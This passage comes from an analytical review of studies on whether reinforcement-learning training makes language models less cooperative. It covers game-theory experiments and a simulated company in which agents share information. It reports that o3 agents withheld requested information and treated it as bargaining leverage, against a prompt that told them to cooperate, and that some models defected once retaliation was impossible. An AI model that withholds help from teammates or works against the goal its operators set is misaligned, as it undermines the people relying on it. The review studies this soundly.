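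The volunteer's dilemma results make it less clear that the model became self-centred, because a competent selfish player would have scored higher. In the version of the game where volunteers give up the least, they lose one-eighth of the benefit that volunteering brings, so a lone volunteer comes out well ahead. After maths training, the model volunteered in only 16.5% of its decisions in this version. With three players, that is about one volunteer every two rounds, so in at least half of the rounds nobody volunteered and all three players scored zero.

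The fall in the public goods game also depends heavily on repeated play. In one-off decisions, the seven families' aligned models contributed more on average than their SFT models, and the results vary too little for DeepSeekMath to have fallen by more than about 8 points. Over 200 rounds, it fell by 32 points. Small differences may have accumulated as each copy of the model reacted to the others' refusals to contribute. The wording may also matter, because only the repeated game's prompt includes an instruction to aim for long-run points.

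Another possibility is that reinforcement learning made the model more consistent. *DeepSeekMath* reports that training improved the answer the model gave most often, but not its chance of finding the right answer at least once in many attempts. The paper suggests that training mostly promoted answers the model could already produce. If the same happened in games, options that the SFT model usually chose should become more common and the rest rarer. This fits the public goods, donation and volunteer games, in which the SFT model usually declined to cooperate. But the SFT model cooperated 59% of the time in the common resource game, and that rate fell to 22% after reinforcement learning when it should have risen. The rate in the assurance game also moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted, so greater consistency is at best part of the explanation.

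### Nemotron-Cascade: one family, four more stages

NVIDIA trained the other relevant family, Nemotron-Cascade, with several kinds of reinforcement learning, one after another, and released a checkpoint after each (*Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025). CoopShift therefore includes a separate study of seven checkpoints from the 8-billion-parameter version.

Instruction-following training came after SFT and RLHF, and used a program to check whether answers obeyed explicit constraints such as a word limit. The maths stage rewarded correct final answers, the code stage rewarded programs that passed every test, and the last stage, software engineering, rewarded repairs to existing code.

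The table gives average cooperation, in percent, across the six two-option games.

| Checkpoint | One-off decisions | Two past rounds visible | Forty past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 |
| SFT | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| RLHF | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 |
| Instruction-following RL | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| Maths RL | 63.4 | 69.1 | 57.5 |
| Code RL | 59.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 |
| Software-engineering RL | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 |

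With forty rounds visible, cooperation rose by 1.6 points after maths training, fell by 2.0 after code training and fell by another 1.3 after software-engineering training. Rates at these checkpoints typically varied by 2 to 4 points from run to run, so none of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

Code training has a clearer effect elsewhere in the table. It lowered cooperation by 6.0 points when two rounds were visible, far more than the run-to-run variation of about one point, and by 3.5 points in one-off decisions. Maths training lowered one-off cooperation by 2.7 points but raised it by 1.5 with two rounds visible. From just before maths training to the end of the sequence, cooperation fell by 5.7 points in one-off decisions, 2.9 with two rounds visible and 1.7 with forty. This is some evidence that the training reduces cooperation, mostly in the code stage, but the effect is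 small, and it is weakest in the long-history games where DeepSeekMath's cooperation collapsed.

After code training, increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by 7.5 points, compared with 11.6 before. The smaller drop isn't an improvement, because it came from lower cooperation with a short history rather than higher cooperation with a long one.

Instruction-following training produced by far the largest change of any stage after SFT, raising cooperation by 17.2 points with forty rounds visible. This stage is also solo RLVR, so if solo episodes with automatic scoring were enough to make a model self-centred, it should have lowered cooperation too. The behaviour being rewarded seems to matter more than the absence of teammates.

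It isn't clear why learning to obey a word limit would make a model more cooperative. The model may have become better at following the prompt's request to aim for long-run points. Shorter reasoning might also explain it. Instruction-following training shortened this model's reasoning, and *The Memory Curse* found that cooperation often held up better when models didn't reason explicitly. But RLHF had also shortened the model's reasoning sharply, and cooperation in the long-history games fell at that stage.

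### Why the two families may differ

After maths training, cooperation fell by more than 20 points in one family and rose negligibly in the other. One obvious difference between the families is their earlier training. Nemotron-Cascade's SFT included 2.8 million general examples, covering conversation, creative writing and role-play, and was followed by preference and instruction training. DeepSeekMath is a specialist model that went directly from SFT to reinforcement learning on maths. It may have learned less about ordinary conversation, and might treat a game prompt as another exercise.

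The amount of training also differs. *Nemotron-Cascade* lists about 3,000 updates for the instruction-following stage, compared with three phases of 100 to 200 each for maths. A longer maths stage might have done more damage. Scores on NVIDIA's own tests of how well the model answers general requests hardly changed during maths and code training, which is consistent with the cooperation results. Only DeepSeekMath's training penalised departures from the starting model, which should have limited change, yet DeepSeekMath changed more.

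One family on each side is too few to choose between these explanations. The stages in Nemotron-Cascade also came in a fixed order, so each result describes a kind of training at one point in the sequence. Code training might have had a different effect straight after SFT.

### Does a change at SFT clear reinforcement learning?

Most of the change is already present after SFT, which seems to favour the rival explanation that models learn bad teamwork from their examples. The evidence from Nemotron-Cascade is less clear, because models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which DeepSeek had trained with RLVR, wrote most of the answers in its SFT data, including nearly all of those for maths and code. Nemotron-Cascade could have picked up habits from RLVR by imitating those models, before it had any RLVR itself. This can't explain the whole pattern, because cooperation also fell after DeepSeekMath's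 SFT, which dates from 2024, before R1 existed.

Studies of other behaviour also point to SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and SFT. The released and SFT-only versions scored about the same on tests of misaligned decisions, unsafe answers and cheating at a programming task. Both models are far larger than any in CoopShift, and the released versions had been through full commercial training, including reinforcement learning. However, none of the tests measured cooperation, and Google DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families.

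*Value Drifts* (2025) found something similar for the opinions that models express. SFT largely set these opinions, and preference training on widely used datasets changed them little, although training on answers with deliberately contrasting values could override them. There may be a general reason for this. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same maths problems with SFT and with reinforcement learning, and SFT damaged its general knowledge more. That fits the small changes in Nemotron-Cascade better than the large one in DeepSeekMath.

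A model can become more concerned with safety and less cooperative in games during the same stage of training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, found that safety-related values in OLMo-3, one of the seven families in CoopShift, became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. OLMo-3's cooperation in the common resource game, however, fell from 48% to 13% during SFT, and DPO left its average over the five games in the first table of cooperation rates almost unchanged.

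### The comparison that would settle more

Small models can respond to things unrelated to incentives. In the common resource game, Liu and colleagues raised in four steps the reward for taking more, so restraint should have fallen steadily. DeepSeekMath's maths-trained model instead chose restraint 8.8%, 36.5%, 34.4% and 8.9% of the time. Some detail of the prompts or numbers must have mattered more than the payoffs. A larger model might ignore that detail, and might also sustain cooperation better or defect more skilfully.

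The games also differ from work in that players don't discuss a plan, divide up a job or see one another's files, and they usually lose points by cooperating. A model that keeps its point in a public goods game might still warn a colleague about a changed function. Nor did either family train in anything like the 50-turn coding episodes that Li and colleagues used. Nemotron-Cascade's software-engineering stage gave the model the relevant files and asked for a repair in a single answer. The reward was based on another language model's judgment of how closely that repair matched one written by a human, and no tests were run. The stage therefore rewarded doing what a particular programmer had done, rather than getting the tests to pass by any route.

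OLMo-3 and Tülu 3 both have public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but CoopShift tests neither model past its DPO version. Running the same games on the later checkpoints would give a better comparison, because it would add two model families in which RLVR directly follows preference training.

A training experiment would give even stronger evidence. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) has a suitable design, though it studies whether models bluff about the correctness of code. It trained some models with rewards from a program that checked their answers, and others with rewards given at random, as often as the starting model had succeeded. Any difference between the two groups must come from what the checker rewarded. To test cooperation, researchers could train one copy of a model on solo coding tasks with real tests and another on the same tasks with the same kind of random rewards, then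 have both play the games or work with a partner. The random rewards are a necessary control because Mao and colleagues found that even rewards decided by coin toss can change a model's behaviour.

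## Reasoning and non-reasoning models in games where cooperation costs something

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers teach this mainly through RLVR, so reasoning models have usually had far more automatically scored solo training than models that answer directly. Few researchers can get checkpoints of commercial models from before and after that training, but anyone can pay to test OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in the same game. If solo training makes models self-centred, o1 should cooperate less than GPT-4o.

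The test is indirect because the two models differ in more than RLVR. Their data, size and preference training may also differ, and o1 reasons at length before each choice, which could change its answer regardless of what it learned from RLVR.

### One decision with a stranger

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game. In the dictator game, a model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each either keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players choose whether to contribute to a pool that is doubled and split equally, so a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from its own contribution.

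The table shows the change from the model that answers directly to its reasoning counterpart.

| Pair | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
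| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

In every pair, the reasoning model cooperated less than the non-reasoning one, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and Claude's cooperation fell only slightly.

The Google result is weaker than it looks, because Gemini 2.0 Flash may have preferred whichever answer came first. The cooperative choice was always called Option A and listed first. In two further games, Option A meant paying to punish a player who had behaved selfishly. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of its 400 trials across the four games with two options. A preference for the first answer can't explain GPT-4o's behaviour, because GPT-4o picked Option A in only 13 of 100 trials in one of the punishment games.

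A model that cared only about its own points would give nothing in the dictator game, because giving points away there is a pure loss. But o1 gave nothing in only 16% of trials. It gave 42 points on average, which means it gave about half in the other trials. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, people typically give 20 to 30%. o1 may have been reproducing a familiar answer to each game, with an even split in the dictator game and defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

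### Repeated games with a shared pool

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups almost always contributed, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time. The all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and the all-o1 groups earned 740. Judging by their size, these figures are how much more the whole group earned than if every member had kept every point, which could be at most 4,000.

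In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players grew. With two of each, contributions started at about 57% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, while o1 contributed more than it did among its own copies. So o1 took account of what the other players did rather than treating them as background.

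Groups of people often keep free riders in check by punishing them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models would do the same. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a sanctioning institution and one without rewards or punishments. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking three away. Each agent then contributed up to 20 tokens to its institution's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members. Including the tokens set aside for sanctions, an agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

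| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
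| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The five lowest contributors are all OpenAI reasoning models (o3-mini counts three times, once at each reasoning-effort setting), so their low contributions may reflect that company's methods rather than reasoning. Free-riding was common only in o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly stuck to about 10 tokens whatever happened, which looks more like rigidity than exploitation.

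Llama chose the sanctioning institution in over 99% of rounds and o1-mini in 28%. In the human experiment that the design was based on, people also ended up choosing the sanctioning institution, and they contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They mainly used punishment, whereas every model preferred rewards.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. In decisions about how much to contribute, cooperation was a stated reason 91.5% of the time for the models whose groups became more cooperative, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed. Free-riding was an explicit reason in 28.3% of o1-mini's decisions and almost none of the other models'. One of o1-mini's explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

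The cooperative models also gave their own payoffs as a reason. Llama explained one full contribution as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". When choosing an institution, both groups of models cited payoff maximisation about 94% of the time. So their stated reasons differed largely over how to earn more. Llama expected contributing to raise its earnings and o1-mini did not, but o1-mini earned slightly less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had ever contributed. Written reasons may not be the real causes of a choice, but o1-mini's earnings also suggest a failure of strategy as well as of goodwill.

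### What happened with newer models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports different results. Models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, described as an investment game, against scripted partners. Both players earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 2 and the defector earned 7.

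The partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation. Its strategy was either generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating. The model also received an uncaptioned picture of the partner's face, which reacted to each round.

The reasoning models were no less cooperative overall than the non-reasoning models. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8% of rounds and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56.7%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2. Reasoning models also cooperated far more with generous partners (91.2% of the time) than with extortionate ones (17.7%).

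de Melo and colleagues report that reasoning models tended to give more weight to the partner's strategy than the older models did. That is mostly a result about Google. Their measure of this weight, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.86 in Gemini 3. It hardly moved between the two Claude models (0.96 and 0.95) or the two from OpenAI (0.72 and 0.69).

They also ran a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 8 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 7 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying the partner. The three reasoning models cooperated in every round of all 54 runs. With thinking set to its minimum, they defected once. Six open models, including some reasoning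 models, sometimes defected.

A perfectly selfish player would also cooperate every time in the harmony game, so the result is evidence of understanding rather than goodwill. It rules out a general habit of refusing to cooperate. It also makes the high cooperation of older models harder to interpret, because a model that fails to see when cooperating raises its own payoff may also fail to see when cooperating lowers it.

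The last round of the prisoner's dilemma is more revealing because the models knew how many rounds there were and could defect at the end without risking retaliation. Defecting against a generous partner in that round would give the model 2 more points and the partner 3 fewer. The table shows the percentage of last-round decisions in which each model cooperated with a generous partner.

| Developer | Older model | Reasoning model |
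|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3: 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |

In all 90 games, GPT-5.2 cooperated for as long as cooperation could bring a return and then stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a reasoning model, never followed this pattern. Heavy training in reasoning can therefore accompany either behaviour, and something else in each company's methods must matter a great deal. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the generations of models differ in many other ways. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in separate runs.

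*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* supports this on a larger scale, with 25 models and 38 games. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's reasoning ability, size or generation. In OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar period. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. All 25 models did reasonably well in coordination games, where players benefit from matching each other, so the models that defected in dilemmas could still work with a partner.

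The same study casts doubt on using any single prompt to measure a model's disposition. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at least 96% of Li and Shirado's trials, but its cooperation rate in this study did not exceed 18.5% in any round. Here the labels and order of the options were random, and the model was told that it would play ten rounds. Some difference of this kind changed its behaviour more than adding reasoning changed the behaviour of most models.

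The broad claim that reasoning models cooperate less has not held up in models from late 2025 and early 2026. Some small OpenAI models still cooperate little, and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro still defect in the last round.

### Does thinking lower cooperation by itself?

o1's low scores may come from thinking before it answers rather than from the reward that trained it. To test whether thinking first makes a model less cooperative, Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to write out its reasoning in the public goods game. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps of reasoning, and five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half.

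Prompting alone reproduced 63 points of the 76-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, since GPT-4o's training was the same throughout. With 100 trials each, the remaining 13-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The result for reflection is less persuasive than the result for written steps, because asking anyone to reconsider an answer hints that it was wrong.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues ran the opposite test by telling ordinary models to decide without reasoning. In one of four games, with eighty past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. That was the worst case for this model. In the other three games, it cooperated 100% of the time while reasoning.

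Models with a built-in thinking mode show much smaller effects. Claude 3.7 lost only 4 to 6 points when Li and Shirado switched thinking on. In the 25-model study, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a point. Average contributions by o3-mini rose with the effort setting, although the highest setting had only one run. These comparisons suggest that thinking isn't enough to lower cooperation. They don't rule out an effect of RLVR, because any change it made to a model's habits would be present in both modes.

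The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *SODE* (2026), a study of social dilemmas, found that reasoning models often calculated the expected payoff of a single turn and defected when cooperating would have served them better. A reminder about the long run, with no change to the payoffs or rules, made a reasoning model distinguish more sharply between partners with different strategies. Its sensitivity rose from 0.53 to 0.80 on the study's scale, while a non-reasoning model showed little consistent change. If the reasoning model were simply indifferent to its partner, a brief reminder would probably not have helped so much.

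RLVR could still be responsible for the narrow calculation. It rewards reasoning that leads to a correct answer on a self-contained problem, and a model may reason the same way in a game with another person. Saying that the model has learned this habit of analysis is a weaker claim than saying it treats every task as its own. To test whether RLVR teaches the habit, researchers would need checkpoints from before and after RLVR, each playing with and without written reasoning.

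### Is keeping the points the right answer?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants as many points as possible should always defect, which here means keeping the points. On this view, o1 answered correctly and GPT-4o didn't. Game theory examiners would also mark "defect" as correct, and nobody would take that answer as evidence that a student works badly with others.

The objection assumes that the prompts tell the model to maximise its own score, but neither Li and Shirado's prompts nor those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* do so. Li and Shirado wrote that preferable strategies were uncertain. The models that defected therefore supplied a selfish goal themselves, which gives the hypothesis some support. But the prompts do call the task a game and count points for each player. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also showed agents their rank in earlier rounds and asked them to "reason deeply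 about the best strategy". An agent could easily take that as a contest.

To test the effect of wording, they described the game as a community project in which members invest. Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, while Llama's stayed at zero. They concluded that the wording made no significant difference. It is hard to be sure from a single run, but a fall of nearly 24 points is roughly what one would expect if o1-mini was free-riding partly because it treated the prompt as a game.

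o1 also looks less unusual when compared with people, who cooperate in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, according to an analysis cited in the 25-model study. o1's rate of 16% is closer to that than GPT-4o's 95%. GPT-4o may cooperate so often more because preference training rewards agreeable answers than because it understands what a group needs. If so, the gap between the two models is a poor measure of how much damage RLVR did.

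Calling the models' choices rational is a weaker defence in repeated games, where even a selfish player can gain by cooperating. It doesn't excuse the o1 groups and o1-mini, which failed to settle into cooperation and did worse as a result.

It also doesn't settle what GPT-5.2's last-round defections mean. Defecting in that round is best for the player but reduces the pair's combined score from 10 to 9. GPT-5.2 chose what was best for itself, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as if choosing what was best for the pair. But GPT-5.2 had an anonymous partner, its own score, and no team or shared goal, so it might behave quite differently toward a colleague on a joint task. Games in which cooperating lowers a player's own score can't separate a model that doesn't care about its partner from one that cares but won't give up points, which is why Yadav and colleagues let models help at no loss to themselves.

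## Experiments in which helping a teammate costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues put ten agents in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with ten that no other agent has. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces drawn at random from the 100. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, earn $10,000 and get a new task. At the start, an agent has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of holding all four pieces for a given task, so almost every task requires help from other agents.

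On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds each piece. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends. It can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns from the task and carries no penalty for the sender. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the company's total revenue by cooperating with the others.

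### Why sharing is free, and how much a group can earn

Yadav and colleagues show a sample of what an agent sees in round 12. Agents 4 and 7 have earned $80,000 each, and the whole group has earned $720,000. Suppose agent 7 needs one more piece, which agent 4 holds. If agent 4 sends it, agent 7 can submit its task, which brings agent 7 to $90,000 and the group to $730,000. Agent 4 stays at $80,000 either way, because its payoff is just $10,000 for each task it submits.

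A selfish agent may still have an indirect reason to refuse, because a piece another agent needs can be useful in a trade. In the sample, agent 7 asks for a customer analysis and agent 4 replies, "What can you offer in exchange?" An agent loses nothing by helping in any single exchange, but one that cares only about its own tasks might expect to gain over 20 rounds by withholding pieces until it gets something in return.

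To find out how much a fully cooperative group could achieve, the researchers wrote a simple program that asks for every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. Each task takes two rounds, because an agent asks for pieces in one round, the holders reply during their own turns, and the agent submits in the next round. An agent lists all its actions for a turn at once, so it can't ask for the pieces of its replacement task until the round after it submits. At that pace, 10 agents with 2 tasks each would finish 200 tasks in the ten cycles that fit into 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, because copies of the pieces spread through the group and made later tasks quicker.

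### Results for eight models

The experiment tested eight models from 2025, with five runs for each. All ten agents in a run used the same model. The table gives the number of tasks each group completed, that number as a share of the 204-task ceiling, the share of requests agents answered truthfully, and the share of tasks they submitted once they had all four pieces.

| Model | Tasks | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
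|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 79% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 65% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 46% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 39% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 30% | 66% | 68% |
| o3 | 34 | 17% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 6% | 77% | 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds 100% because its agents also sent pieces that nobody had asked for. o3 is a stronger model than o3-mini but completed a third as many tasks. Across the eight models, general ability, measured by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, had almost no correlation with the number of tasks completed (0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

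Agents can answer a low share of requests without withholding anything important, because several agents may hold the same piece of information and an agent that asks all of them needs only one reply. In a later condition, DeepSeek-R1 answered 57% of requests and still completed 166 tasks.

The top and bottom of the ranking are also more reliable than the middle. In 30-round games, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83% of the ceiling and o3 reached 25%. But DeepSeek-R1 completed 76 of a possible 100 tasks (76%) in ten rounds, 94 of 204 (46%) in twenty and 215 of 314 (68%) in thirty. Its 20-round score looks unusually low, and the length of the game doesn't explain why.

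### Testing willingness and skill separately

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate cooperation failures from competence failures. With automatic requests, the environment asks for every piece an agent lacks, and the agents decide whether to send what others need. With automatic replies, the environment answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. Low scores should therefore indicate unwillingness when requests are automatic and a lack of skill when replies are automatic.

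| Model | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 15% | 95% |

The figures are shares of the ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking. o3 asked well but often failed to share, since it completed nearly every possible task when replies were automatic and very few when they had to come from other copies of o3. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information or delayed sending it.

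That conclusion is too strong, because agents still have to submit their own tasks when requests are automatic. In that condition, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks it had all four pieces for, compared with 100% when replies were automatic. An unsubmitted task earns nothing for anyone and takes up one of the agent's two task slots. A self-centred agent should be especially quick to submit its own work, so something other than selfishness must account for part of o3's 15%.

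There is still good evidence of withholding. o3 answered 62% of the automatic requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 94% to 96%. This comparison is fairer than the one in free play because requests were made automatically for all four models.

### Why o3-mini did worse when it didn't have to ask

Automatic requests cut o3-mini's output from 103 tasks to 35, even though they should make the work easier. Each agent starts with a tenth of the information, so a typical early task needs three or four pieces from other agents. If the o3-mini agents had simply been unwilling to share, they could not have completed 103 tasks in free play.

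With automatic requests, o3-mini still answered 77% of them, but it submitted only 61% of its ready tasks, compared with 95% in free play. It may have been overloaded. Multiplying tasks by messages per task gives roughly 820 messages in a run with automatic requests and 450 in free play. Or asking may help an agent keep track of its work. An agent that writes its own requests has to work out what each task lacks, so it may be more likely to notice when the last piece arrives. The experiment doesn't test either explanation, but both fit the fall in submissions better than unwillingness does.

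Other experiments show that a lack of skill can easily look like withholding. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gave one agent an error code and another a manual listing what to do about each code. The agent with the code only had to pass it on, and had no reason to keep it secret. Two Qwen models passed it on every time and got all 100 answers right. A small Gemma model left the code out of 32 of its 50 exchanges.

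A teammate can also receive all the information it needs and still fail to finish the task. When Chu and Shen had agents send a whole table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when it had room for eight times as much reasoning.

Agents may also fail to recognise that they have information others lack. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with 65 group decisions. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four receive the same seven facts, which point to the wrong place, and each also receives one fact that the others lack, such as that a dam is about to release water. The agents lose nothing by talking, and they share the goal of finding the right answer.

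Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a missing fact once somebody mentioned it, but they tended to settle on what everyone already knew. Groups of people had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where 38.5% were correct after discussion and 60.4% were correct when each person had all the facts. People make this mistake without any RLVR, so the mistake is poor evidence that solo training makes models withhold information. o3's case is different because its teammates asked for particular pieces of information by name.

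### What the agents wrote about sharing

Yadav and colleagues required each agent to explain its strategy every round in "private thoughts" that no other agent could see. They collected 8,807 of these and used a program to search them for words and phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first.

Such language appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. The rate was 0.3% or less for the other five models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had none. One o3 agent wrote that a piece would be "a great bargaining chip". The rules did not require trading, and a group that bargains over each piece will finish fewer tasks than one that answers every request.

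The search was crude and would, for example, count "leverage the directory" as bargaining. But the gap between 39.3% and zero is far too large for a few such errors to explain, and it is consistent with o3's low rate of answering automatic requests. The search flagged only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts, even though o3-mini completed just 27 tasks on average in those runs. This is further evidence that unwillingness was not the main cause of its failures.

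Some of o3's withholding may have come from a misunderstanding. One of its agents planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", but agents keep a copy of whatever they send. The fixed text of the prompt uses the word "transfer" and doesn't mention the copy. An agent could discover this by checking its own list after sending something, and the better cooperators shared freely with the same prompt. Still, if an agent thinks it will lose information it needs by sending it, helping isn't free from its point of view.

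In its thoughts, o3 treats other agents partly as a means of finishing its own tasks, which is close to self-centred framing. It invented a trading strategy, which a merely indifferent agent would have no reason to do.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the set-up, one at a time. One added explicit instructions to request everything needed, send whatever others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The last hid the other agents' earnings and public system messages, and removed each agent's record of its earlier thoughts. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

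| Model | No change | Explicit instructions | $1,000 bonus | Earnings and records hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

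The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as expected if the model had been indifferent to its teammates and now had a reason to help. But a perfectly selfish agent would send everything once each piece earned it money, whereas o3 answered only 69% of requests with the bonus, up from 60%. It still reached just half the ceiling. The bonus also strongly hints that the designers want agents to share, so it may have cleared up a misunderstanding as well as changed the incentives.

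Explicit instructions almost doubled o3's output without changing any payoffs. They helped GPT-5-mini even more than o3, and more than the bonus did, although the test with automatic requests had suggested that GPT-5-mini was unwilling rather than unskilled. A model that works much better after a plain list of steps may have been willing to follow the original instruction but unable to work out what it required. But the instructions cover asking and submitting as well as sending, so the improvement could have come from any of the three.

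The experiment that hides earnings tests whether agents had read the prompt as a contest. The original prompt lists every agent's revenue and marks the reader's own line with "YOU", which could easily look like a ranking. Removing the list helped o3-mini and GPT-5-mini considerably. For o3, the rise from 34 to 42 tasks is within the variation between runs, so seeing the other agents' revenue was probably not its main problem. Agents also lost their earlier thoughts, so even the larger gains could have come from forgetting old grievances and deals.

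### What differences between developers say about training

Google and Anthropic also trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning, and both models shared information almost every time the environment prompted them to. DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning came largely from RLVR, answered 96% of automatic requests. So such training alone isn't enough to make a model withhold free help.

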